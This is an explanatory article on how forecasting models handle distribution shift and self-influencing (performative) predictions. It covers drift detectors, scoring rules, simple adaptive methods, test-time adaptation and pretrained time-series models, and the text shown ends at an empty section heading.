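# How forecasting models cope with changing conditions and with the effects of their own predictions

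## How changing conditions and published forecasts undermine prediction

A forecasting model is a rule that turns present information into a statement about the future. Analysts fit the rule to past data, so its accuracy depends on how closely the future resembles that past. Conditions can change for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as a new law or an unusually cold winter. They can also change because people act on the forecast and thereby alter the outcome.

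Changing conditions and the publication of a forecast can both make a forecast of travel time wrong. Imagine a ten-kilometre main road into a town that carries 1,000 cars an hour in the morning peak. An analyst has fitted a model to last year's traffic and found that the trip takes ten minutes on an empty road, plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour. The model uses the previous morning's car count to make its forecast. On an ordinary day it forecasts 20 minutes, and the trip takes 20 minutes.

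Then road works close a lane. Every 100 cars now add two minutes to the drive instead of one, so with the same 1,000 cars it takes 30 minutes, but the forecast is still 20.

Suppose instead that the crew never comes, but a navigation app publishes the forecast. Twenty minutes looks better than the side road, so another 1,000 drivers switch to the main road, and the 2,000 cars need 30 minutes. The old rule of one minute per 100 cars still holds, but the forecast is wrong because drivers acted on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism with a crowd leaving a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, an app recommends a small country road, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest route.

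### Outside change and change caused by the forecast

In both cases, the error record shows a forecast of 20 minutes and an outcome of 30. A car counter can help distinguish them, since it registers 1,000 cars during the road works and 2,000 after the launch of the app. But a rail strike could also put 2,000 cars on the road, with the same counts and travel times as in the app's case. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that changes with different causes can look identical in the joint distribution of the data, which describes how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs.

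*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intrinsic drift, which is change from outside the model, from performative drift, which is change caused by the model's own predictions. Many operators of forecasting systems run a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when the incoming data or the errors change. The alarm does not show which kind of drift triggered it, and both can occur at once.

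The operator can tell the two causes apart by deliberately changing the forecast. Suppose it publishes 30 minutes instead of 20. If road works caused the delay and nobody reads the app, the trip still takes 30 minutes. If drivers responding to the forecast caused it, some of them go back to the side road; say that 1,500 cars remain, and the trip takes 25 minutes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write this dependence as a response function R, which gives the outcome caused by publishing a given forecast. If drivers respond to the app, R(20) = 30 and R(30) = 25; if road works are the only cause, R is 30 for every forecast.

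Gower-Winter and colleagues base a detection method on this idea. For a trial period, they assign predictions in a fixed alternating pattern instead of using the model, then test whether the incoming data follow that pattern. This makes some predictions deliberately wrong, which a road operator might accept for a few mornings but a hospital often could not.

The traffic forecast is self-negating because a low number attracts the cars that make it false. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which strains the applicant's budget, and the applicant defaults. The error record is misleading in this case, because the forecast's effect on the outcome makes the model look accurate. A detector that checks only for rising errors would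 raise no alarm. Machine-learning researchers study both kinds of forecast as performative prediction, in which the forecast itself affects the outcome or the data.

### What can change, and how quickly

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can take several forms on the road.

The inputs can change while the rule stays the same. A new housing estate raises the morning count from 1,000 cars to 1,500, and the trip takes 25 minutes, as the rule implies. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It mainly harms forecasts when the new inputs lie outside the range of the old data. If no morning last year had 1,500 cars, nobody has tested the rule at that volume.

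The relation between inputs and outcome can change. The lane closure is an example, since 1,000 cars used to mean 20 minutes and now mean 30. In its narrower sense, "concept drift" means a change in this relation over time, but usage varies. Barboza and colleagues apply the term to any change in the joint distribution, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "real concept drift", "concept shift" and "conditional shift" among the names for a change in the relation alone.

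The level of the whole series can change. A lower speed limit adds five minutes to every trip, so an ordinary morning takes 25 minutes instead of 20, and a morning with 2,000 cars takes 35 instead of 30. A structural break is an abrupt and lasting change in the process behind a series, most often in its average level. Strictly speaking, the speed limit also changes the relation between the number of cars and the trip time, but adding five minutes to every forecast corrects for it. No single correction works after the lane closure, because the forecast is ten minutes short at 1,000 cars and twenty minutes short at 2,000. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) treats changes in a series' own average and spread as a separate problem from concept drift for a similar reason. The usual remedy for these changes is normalisation,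 in which the software rescales each stretch of data to a standard average and spread before the model processes it, then reverses the rescaling on the model's output.

Whether a change counts as a change of inputs or a changed relation depends partly on which inputs the model has. Much of what looks like a changed relation is a change in something that nobody recorded. If the analyst adds the number of open lanes to the model, and the old data include some mornings with a lane shut, the same closure becomes a change of inputs that the model can handle.

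Either kind of change, in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcome, can be caused by the forecast itself or by something else. The drivers who follow the app change the inputs. If the police read a forecast of 30 minutes and send an officer to direct traffic, each car causes less delay than before, so the forecast has changed the relation. Fybish and Susnjak give clinical examples of both. A system that predicts which patients are urgent can change who comes to the hospital without changing the link between symptoms and illness. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission can trigger extra care that keeps them at home, which changes the link between their characteristics and readmission.

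Speed matters as much as kind:

- In an abrupt change, the trip takes 20 minutes on Friday and 30 on Monday.
- In a gradual change, old and new conditions alternate for a while and the new ones slowly take over. If the crew closes the lane on one morning in the first week, two in the second and so on, each trip takes either 20 or 30 minutes, and the weekly average climbs from 22 to 30 over five weeks.
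- A recurring change comes back: 20 minutes in the school holidays, 25 in term time, 20 again in the next holidays. A model with the school calendar as an input can learn the pattern.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes gradual change, in which old and new conditions alternate, from incremental change, in which conditions shift steadily. If a deteriorating road surface adds a tenth of a minute to a drive each week, the drive takes about five minutes longer after a year, although no single week's increase is alarming.

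### What makes a probability forecast good

A single number such as "20 minutes" does not show how sure the forecaster is. Many forecasts therefore give probabilities, such as a 0.7 probability that the trip will take more than 25 minutes. One morning cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong, so its quality has to be judged over many mornings.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the mornings given a 0.7 probability of being slow should turn out slow. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and it depends only on the forecast. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are sharper than probabilities near 0.5, and a range of 18 to 22 minutes is sharper than one of 10 to 40. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007) that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts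 that are still calibrated.

A scoring rule combines the two in one number. The best known, the Brier score, comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that slow trips really do occur on 70% of mornings. A forecaster who always states 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on a slow morning and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on a fast one. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who always states 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. In general, if the event has probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

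p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster cannot control the term p(1 − p). The term (f − p)² is the penalty for stating a forecast f that differs from p.

That property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other statement does equally well, which is true of the Brier score. Many plausible scores are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of the squared difference, with lower scores being better, an honest forecast of 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.42 and a false claim of certainty 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Propriety also depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome, an assumption the navigation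 app violates.

The Brier score rewards sharpness as well. Suppose lorries deliver to the building site on half of all mornings, and a trip is slow with probability 0.9 on those mornings and 0.5 on the others. A constant forecast of 0.7 is calibrated and scores 0.21. A forecaster who checks the delivery schedule and states 0.9 or 0.5 accordingly is also calibrated, but gets a better (lower) score of 0.17.

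A forecast can be calibrated over a long period and still miss a shift completely. Suppose the two conditions occur one after the other, with a probability of 0.5 from January to June and 0.9 from July to December. A constant forecast of 0.7 is still calibrated over the whole year, but it is off by 0.2 every day.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores can be compared directly only over the same set of situations, because some things are harder to predict than others. If the works get worse and 95% of mornings are slow, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to about 0.05, with no gain in skill. Scoring conventions also differ. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared differences for "yes" and "no" and reverse the sign, so a score of 0.21 becomes −0.42.

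### Three meanings of robustness

People call a forecasting model robust when it copes well with change, but they may mean different things: that it loses little accuracy, that it recovers quickly, or that its stated uncertainty stays accurate while it recovers.

In the earlier example, a lane closes on Monday and the trip goes from 20 minutes to 30. A model that includes the number of open lanes, but estimates their effect slightly wrong, predicts 28 minutes on Monday and every day after. It loses little accuracy, but it stays 2 minutes off. A model that repeats the previous morning's travel time is 10 minutes off on Monday and exactly right from Tuesday on, so it recovers quickly. Over the first three mornings, the errors add up to 6 minutes for the first model and 10 for the second. Over the first ten mornings, they add up to 20 and 10. The better choice depends on how long each change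 lasts and how soon the next one comes.

Honest uncertainty means giving a range around the forecast that widens when the forecast becomes less reliable. A model might give 18 to 22 minutes in normal weeks and 15 to 35 as soon as the works begin. Its central estimate may still be poor, but a commuter with a train to catch knows to leave early. The usual measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals, but this average can also hide failures. If the works last 20 of the year's 250 working days, intervals that miss on all 20 of those days, when commuters need them most, and on only 5 others still have 90% coverage.

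A backtest, in which a model forecasts past periods as if they were still ahead, can measure all of this if no later information leaks into it. But it cannot show how drivers would have reacted to a forecast that nobody published.

### Five views on what to do

Researchers disagree about the remedy, partly because they have different failures in mind.

- The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry favour simple models that adapt quickly, because they regard sudden changes in level as the main cause of large forecast errors.
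- The builders of pretrained time-series models, large models that learn from many series and then forecast new ones without further training, count on varied training data to prepare a model for conditions that are new to the series at hand.
- Barboza and colleagues, like Martin Arjovsky and Bernhard Schölkopf before them, want models to capture the causal mechanisms behind the data, since a mechanism can stay the same when correlations shift.
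- Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer, whose work Gneiting and colleagues describe, treat forecasting as a game against a sceptic and look for strategies with guarantees that need no assumption about how the outcomes arise.
- Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and others, treat a published forecast as an action, and judge a model on the data that its own use brings about.

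## The case for simple models that are updated quickly

Economic forecasters long assumed that their model described the economy well and that the economy's structure would not change over the forecast period. If both assumptions hold, the best plan is to use the model that fits the past most closely. In the late 1990s Clements and Hendry replaced them with the weaker assumptions that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) review the consequences in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*. Under the weaker assumptions, a model that described the past exactly can forecast badly, and a cruder model that adapts quickly can forecast better.

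### Why shifts in level do the most damage

A model can leave out an important variable and still be right on average. Suppose that the drive into town takes 19 minutes on dry mornings and 23 on wet ones, that a quarter of mornings are wet, and that a model ignores rain. It forecasts the average, 20 minutes, every morning. This is too low on wet mornings and too high on dry ones, but the errors cancel out over time, and next year's errors will look like last year's. Castle and colleagues prove more generally that omitting a variable widens the spread of the errors but does not bias the forecasts, as long as the variable keeps its old average. A change in how strongly an input matters has the same effect if the averages don't change.

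A shift in the average itself is different. Take a model that expects half of yesterday's deviation from the usual 20 minutes to persist:

forecast = 20 + 0.5 × (yesterday's time − 20).

Suppose a model forecasts each morning's trip as the average of 20 minutes plus half of yesterday's deviation from 20. This may have been the correct model before a lower speed limit added five minutes to every trip. Once trips settle at 25 minutes, the forecast is 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5, which is 2.5 minutes too short every morning until somebody changes the 20. In general, if the model carries over a share r of yesterday's deviation from the old average and the average moves by D, the error settles at (1 − r)D.

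Econometricians call such models equilibrium-correction models, a class that includes most time-series regressions. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry plot successive two-year forecasts of US GDP around the recession that began in 2008. While GDP fell, one forecast after another pointed back up towards the old path. Castle and Hendry call the plot a hedgehog graph because the forecasts stick out from the line of outcomes like spines.

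A forecaster who predicts the same time as the day before is wrong only on the first morning after the shift. Castle and Hendry found that a method built on this principle forecast UK GDP from 2008 to 2012 with much smaller bias and squared error than a conventional model. They add that this is no reason to accept the method as an explanation of the economy or to base policy on it.

Forecasting competitions independently supported this view. Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, compared 24 methods on 3,003 series and concluded that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. Later results are less one-sided. Slawek Smyl of Uber used a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network to win the 2018 M4 competition, which had 100,000 series.

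*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) reused the M4 data to compare two small neural networks with classical methods. A classical method had the lowest error in nine of ten combinations of data frequency and history length. The networks have fewer than 200,000 parameters, so the result does not apply to large pretrained models.

The same paper isolates the effect of a level shift. Its authors, who work for the company that makes the software they tested, simulated 300 monthly series of 144 observations and made copies that were identical except for one jump of three times the series' typical standard deviation. They then used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions. The seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from a year earlier, lost accuracy only if the jump fell within the last year of its data. A neural network that uses only the latest 18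 observations did badly when the jump fell inside that window and was almost unaffected otherwise. Automatic exponential smoothing lost a little accuracy for any jump six or more months back, and it did far better than the other two when the jump was exactly six months back.

### Correcting a forecast after a break

There are several ways to make a model less attached to its old average. One is differencing: subtract yesterday's forecasting equation from today's, and the constant 20 cancels. The travel-time model becomes

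forecast = yesterday's time + 0.5 × (yesterday's time − the time the day before).

If trips jump from 20 to 25 minutes, this forecast is 5 minutes too low on the first morning, 2.5 minutes too high on the second, and right from the third morning on.

Intercept correction keeps the original model and adds its recent error to the next forecast. If the model has been predicting 22.5 for trips that take 25, the forecaster adds 2.5. Economic forecasters use this method widely, and it requires no theory of what has changed. However, *postshock* (2026) summarises work by Clements and Hendry from 1996 as showing that such corrections reduce bias but can increase the variance of the errors. Castle and colleagues also note that many past forecast failures happened despite these corrections.

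A correction helps only if errors persist from one period to the next. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tested this with breaks that changed how persistent the underlying processes were. After a break that made them more persistent, a correction of fixed strength cut the mean squared error by 45%, and one estimated from past data cut it by 38%. After a break that made them less persistent, the two corrections raised the error by 11% and 21%, respectively. Correction is meant to deal with breaks, but in every scenario it did worse in the first 12 periods after the break than later on.

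Exponential smoothing builds the correction into the forecast itself. The forecaster keeps an estimate of the current level and, after each outcome, moves it a fraction a of the way towards what happened:

new level = old level + a × (outcome − old level).

With a = 1 the forecast repeats yesterday's value, and with a close to 0 it is almost a fixed average. The table shows the trade-off for a series with a constant level plus independent noise of variance 1. A forecaster who knew the level exactly would have an error variance of 1.

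| Fraction a | Share of a level shift still uncorrected after five updates | Error variance when nothing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0% | 2.00 |

Lowering the weight on the newest observation from 1 to 0.5 removes two thirds of the extra variance and leaves 3% of the shift uncorrected after five updates. Economists have similarly replaced the fixed equilibrium in equilibrium-correction models with a smoothed recent estimate. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), the revised models can beat naive forecasts at both short and long horizons while keeping the economic theory in the rest of the model.

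Forecast combination means averaging the forecasts of several models. If two models have independent errors of equal variance, the error of their average has half that variance. A break that adds five minutes to one model's error adds only 2.5 minutes to the average's. In simulations that Castle and Hendry describe, the average of an econometric model, a quickly adapting device and a simple autoregression (a model that predicts a series from its own last value) often had close to the lowest error of any method. They advise dropping very bad models before averaging.

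### How much old data to keep

A forecaster can also estimate the current level from a window of recent observations and discard the rest. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that starting the window before a break, rather than at it, is sometimes better because a larger sample averages out more noise.

Let the noise have variance 1. The level jumped by d, and there are m observations after the jump and k before it. The average of the m new observations has an expected squared error of 1/m. The average of all k + m observations has a smaller variance, 1/(k + m), but the old data pull it away from the new level by kd/(k + m). Its expected squared error is therefore

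1/(k + m) + (kd/(k + m))².

Adding the old data helps if this is less than 1/m. Since 1/m − 1/(k + m) = k/(m(k + m)), the condition is

k²d²/(k + m)² < k/(m(k + m)),

and multiplying both sides by (k + m)²/k² gives

d² < 1/k + 1/m.

With ten new mornings and three old ones, the right-hand side is 0.433, so the old data help if the jump is smaller than about 0.66 standard deviations of the noise. For d = 0.5, including them lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.090, but for d = 1 it raises the error to 0.130. If the analyst adds a full year of 250 old mornings instead of three, even a jump of 0.5 gives an error of 0.235, more than twice that of the ten new mornings alone.

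These are errors in the estimated level. The error in forecasting a single morning also includes that morning's own noise, so for d = 0.5 the comparison is 1.090 against 1.100. Using a few more or fewer old observations hardly matters when the jump is small, but when it is large the forecaster should clearly drop the old data, which requires knowing when the jump happened.

### Drift detectors and retraining

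Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà designed ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, to find that date automatically. They describe it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). The algorithm monitors a stream of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a model's scaled errors, and keeps a window of recent values:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compare the two averages.
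3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any split, raise an alarm, delete the oldest value and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, wait for the next value.

With n = n₀ + n₁, the threshold is

√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ).

If the values are independent and their average has not changed, the probability of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ.

Suppose the operator of the travel-time forecast records a 1 whenever the forecast is off by more than four minutes and a 0 otherwise, and sets δ to 0.05. After 100 good mornings, the speed limit changes and every forecast misses. After four misses, the threshold is 1.08, but two averages of 0s and 1s can differ by at most 1. After five, the threshold is 0.97 and the averages differ by 1, so the alarm goes off. ADWIN then deletes 87 of the 100 old mornings, and five more the next day. If the change had caused a miss only every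 second morning, the alarm would have gone off after about 20 mornings.

A model that triggers an alarm may not need replacing. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes that errors can also grow because shocks to the series have become larger, in which case the old model may still be the best available.

Operators can retrain on a schedule or wait for an alarm. With a monthly schedule, a break at a random time leaves the outdated model in use for half a month on average, and the operator pays for retraining even when nothing has changed. Triggered retraining saves that expense and can be faster, but it depends on a detector that may miss small changes or raise false alarms. (When the forecast itself changes the data, retraining can also set off further change, a problem for the view that treats a forecast as an action.)

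An operator who updates quickly also has very little new data to work with. On the day of the alarm in the example, the operator has data from five mornings in the new regime, which is enough to re-estimate an average but far too few to retrain a neural network. Much of the case for simple models is that a model with one or two adjustable numbers can use the first few observations after a break. An operator can combine both approaches by retraining a large model once a month and applying an intercept correction every day.

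### Test-time adaptation of neural forecasters

Test-time adaptation applies the same idea to deployed neural networks. Usually, the main network stays frozen while a small module, updated as new outcomes arrive, adjusts the network's inputs or outputs.

Papers that propose these methods report moderate gains. *DBCM* (2026) introduces a module that cut mean squared error by an average of 6.2% over 144 settings, compared with 4.1% and 2.6% for the earlier methods TAFAS and PETSA. The reduction was largest on exchange rates, the least stable of the paper's datasets, and reached 25% there in one setting with forecasts 720 steps ahead.

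The results depend heavily on when the module receives the outcomes. A forecast for the next 24 hours cannot be fully scored until those hours have passed, yet some experiments let the module learn from all 24 hours of outcomes after one hour. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, modified the released code of four adaptation methods so that each outcome arrived only when it would in practice. All four methods reduced the error on one of five datasets, a record of electricity transformers known as ETTm1, where the best method cut it from 1.52 to 0.62. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%, and on each of them at least one method was significantly worse than using the network without adaptation. PETSA raised the error on the electricity consumption dataset by 39%.

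Even on ETTm1, a simple linear corrector did better than all four, with an error of 0.56. This fits Clements and Hendry's view quite well, but the simple correctors also failed in some cases. On ETTh2, a second transformer dataset, Fentazi and colleagues' own corrector made forecasts significantly worse once outcomes arrived later than the minimum delay.

Premature outcomes cannot fully explain why the studies disagree. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also withheld outcomes until they were complete, and still found that three methods generally outperformed the frozen network. It used six datasets, five kinds of network and four forecast horizons, whereas Fentazi and colleagues tested the published methods with one kind of network and 24-step forecasts. The gains seem to depend heavily on the network and the data, so operators need to test adaptation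 on their own forecasts before relying on it.

Results for pretrained time-series models are worse. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, gave three such models an adapter that continually re-estimates a slope and an intercept. With feedback timed as it would be in practice, the adapted forecasts were less accurate than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 evaluations. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, found that a different adapter raised weekend error in road traffic forecasts from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles per 15 minutes.

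Han and colleagues also tested a safeguard that monitors the adapter's errors and triggers a partial reset when they look abnormal. Its guarantee against false alarms holds only if every ordering of the errors is equally likely. But each forecast covers the next 96 steps, so successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, and one odd outcome affects many errors in a row. In simulations where nothing changed, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. After one brief disturbance in the weather data, the partial reset made the errors of two of the three adapted models grow out of control. In these runs, the adapter received outcomes immediately. With realistic delays, such breakdowns became rare.

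### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of a rich model that needed quick correction. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, using counts of search terms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the same figure from doctors' reports, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers built the model by searching 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points.

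*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were higher than the CDC's later figures in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the CDC's figure. A simple model that used the CDC's two-week-old reports and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends.

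The errors were also predictable from one week to the next, and an intercept correction works on errors of this kind. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimate with its recent errors, earlier CDC reports and the season, the error fell to 0.232. So the search data contained useful information, but Google was not correcting its estimates as new CDC figures came in.

Part of the drift probably came from changes Google made to its search engine. In June 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if no more people were ill. Lazer and colleagues could not measure how much this contributed, and another common explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Under either explanation,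 something other than the forecast had changed the relation between searches and illness, and a model fitted to the old relation kept overestimating flu.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them into an ensemble, using the median for most of the period. In *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (2022), Cramer, Ray and colleagues found that the ensemble's forecasts of deaths were the most consistently accurate up to October 2021. They also compared 27 individual models with a baseline that carried the latest weekly figure forward. Only about two thirds of the models beat it, although many included detailed accounts of how the disease spreads.

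Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases with a delay. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases. Ensembles again did best overall, but all forecasts, including the most accurate, were worst when case numbers were changing rapidly, which is when hospitals most needed them. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% prediction intervals.

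Quick updating does not fix this, because cases in an epidemic wave keep changing rather than jumping once to a new level. If cases double every week, a forecast that repeats last week's number is always half the actual number. A forecaster can instead assume that last week's growth rate will continue, but then the forecast is too high when the wave turns. After weeks with 100, 200 and 400 cases, the forecast is 800, which is 500 too high if cases fall to 300. Combining models does not help much either if nearly all of them miss the same turn.

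### Reacting late and chasing noise

The main objection to quick updating is that it reacts only after an error has occurred, and the error may be a fluke. If an accident makes a 20-minute trip take 40 minutes, a forecaster who repeats the last value will predict 40 the next day, when the road is clear again. Exponential smoothing with a = 0.3 would predict 26, which is closer but still too high. *Robust approaches to forecasting*, by Castle, Clements and Hendry, therefore studies quickly adapting methods under measurement errors and one-off shocks as well as level shifts. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in neural forecasters, which have to follow real change without letting noise and odd observations destabilise them.

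Castle and colleagues answer that quick adaptation loses some accuracy in quiet times but prevents long runs of errors in the same direction after a break. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on how often breaks occur and how large they are. If the mean is stable and the noise is independent with variance 1, repeating the last value has an expected squared error of 2, while a well-estimated fixed average has about 1. After the mean jumps by three standard deviations, the fixed average has an expected squared error of about 10 until someone re-estimates it. Repeating the last value is therefore more accurate overall if the fixed average would be out of date more than one ninth of the time. For exponential smoothing with a = 0.3, the threshold is only about one fiftieth, ignoring the few periods it needs to catch up.

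Simple models that are updated quickly work well for series that jump occasionally and then stay at the new level, such as travel times after a new speed limit. They work less well when conditions change again before the correction has taken effect, as in an epidemic, or when the first error does the most harm. Castle and Hendry accept that no known method protects against a shift that happens after the forecast is made. A hospital that has to hire nurses four weeks ahead gains little from a model that becomes accurate again in the fifth week. It would need a model that can detect the next wave before it shows up in the forecast errors.

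## The case for large models trained on many kinds of time series

An intercept correction can adjust a forecast only after an earlier forecast has missed. Pretrained time-series models are designed to shorten this delay by doing most of the learning in advance. Developers train one model on a very large collection of series, some of which contain level shifts and changes of regime, and then freeze its parameters. Using the frozen model on a new series is called zero-shot forecasting. The best-known families are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Their developers expect a model trained on enough kinds of series to detect a new regime from a short stretch of recent data.

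### How a frozen model can adapt

Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, describe a family of such models from the French company Mistral and explain why the approach could work. They treat the training data as a collection of possible processes. The ideal forecast for a new series combines what each process would produce next, weighted by how plausible the process is given the history:

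p(future | history) = Σ p(future | history, process) × p(process | history).

This sum gives the best expected score over the training series, so training pushes the network towards it, although the network never calculates the sum.

Suppose a trip that normally takes 20 minutes takes 40. In the training data, 80% of such jumps are one-day accidents and 20% last. After one slow morning, the best forecast puts a probability of 0.8 on a return to 20 minutes. Suppose also that only 5% of accidents lead to a second slow morning. If the next trip takes 40 minutes as well, the probability that the change is lasting rises to

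0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83.

The median forecast therefore rises from 20 minutes to 40 after two observations, although the model's parameters have not changed. Exponential smoothing with a = 0.3 would have reached only about 30 minutes by then.

This works only if jumps on the new road behave like those in the training data. If most jumps on the new road last, the model reacts a day late. According to Petralia and colleagues, too much unpredictable variation in the training data makes forecast ranges too wide even for regular series, and too little makes the model overconfident. Builders can control the mix by generating artificial series. The first TimesFM model used 20% artificial data, while Timestral trains only on artificial series until a shorter final stage that adds real ones.

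### One forecast, step by step

Suppose that every weekday a counter on the main road records 300 cars an hour at night, 1,000 in the morning peak, 600 at midday and 700 in the evening.

1. The user supplies a context window, the stretch of recent history that the model receives. Here it covers three weekdays, or 12 counts.
2. The software subtracts the window's mean, 650, from each count and divides by its standard deviation, 250. Each day becomes −1.4, 1.4, −0.2, 0.2.
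3. The network processes these numbers in short blocks (32 time steps each in Timestral) and returns a forecast in the same units, say −1.3, 1.3, −0.2, 0.2.
4. The software multiplies by 250 and adds 650, which gives 325, 975, 600 and 700 cars.

If the next day is like the others, the forecast is 25 cars off at night and in the morning, and right otherwise.

In practice the network returns a range of values, which Timestral expresses as 21 quantiles for each future step. The outcome should stay below the 0.9 quantile, for example, 90% of the time. Training uses the pinball loss, which for this quantile adds 0.9 for each car the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each car it is too high. The forecast that minimizes the expected loss is therefore the value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten.

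Steps 2 and 4 are called instance normalisation, and they make the model immune to some kinds of change. Bishi and colleagues write such a forecaster as

f(x) = s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + m(x),

where x is the window, m(x) its mean, s(x) its standard deviation and g the network. Suppose that every value in the window changes from x to ax + b, with a above 0. The mean becomes a m(x) + b and the standard deviation a s(x). The network's input is then

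(ax + b − a m(x) − b) / (a s(x)) = (x − m(x))/s(x),

which is the same as before. The network's output is therefore the same too, and converting it back gives

f(ax + b) = a s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + a m(x) + b = a f(x) + b.

The only other condition is that the window is not constant, since s(x) would then be 0. If the outcome y also becomes ay + b, the error changes from f(x) − y to a(f(x) − y), so adding a constant to the series does not change the error, and rescaling the series rescales the error by the same factor.

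Suppose traffic doubles, to 600, 2,000, 1,200 and 1,400 cars. Once the window contains only the new counts, its mean is 1,300 and its standard deviation is 500, so the network receives the same numbers as before. The forecast becomes 650, 1,950, 1,200 and 1,400. The morning error is 50 cars out of 2,000, or 2.5%, the same percentage as the earlier error of 25 out of 1,000.

Bishi and colleagues checked the result on released models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every value changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM 2.5 deviated by less than two parts in ten million. The result may also explain why Han and colleagues' adapter helped so little, since normalisation already adjusts for slope and intercept.

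### Changes that normalisation cannot remove

The proof assumes that the change affects the whole window, which is not true just after a break. For example, a window with three trips of 20 minutes followed by three of 25 has a mean of 22.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the network receives −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. If it returns 0, the forecast is 22.5 minutes, the same mistake that the equilibrium-correction model made, whereas returning 1 gives a forecast of 25. Normalisation does not determine which value the network returns. To return 1, the network has to have learned from other series that steps like this usually last.

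A change in the shape of the daily pattern is harder still. On Saturdays there are no commuters, and the counts are 300, 500, 600 and 700. Rescaling can't turn the weekday counts into these. The night count of 300 and the midday count of 600 are the same on both days, so a must be 1 and b must be 0, but then the morning count would be 1,000 instead of 500. On Friday night, if the window contains only weekdays, the model forecasts 975 cars for Saturday morning, 475 too many. It can do better if the window includes an earlier Saturday or if the user supplies the calendar as an input. Bishi and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a 128-hour window, too short to include an earlier Saturday, and on one of their road networks its error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays.

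Normalisation also discards the absolute level, which sometimes matters. For example, a model might forecast the number of cars in a car park with 500 spaces. If it continues 80, 90, 100 with 110, it must continue 480, 490, 500 with 510, ten more cars than fit, because the two sequences are identical after normalisation. It can avoid this only if the window includes an earlier day when the car park filled up, or if another input gives the capacity.

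### Benchmark results in late 2026

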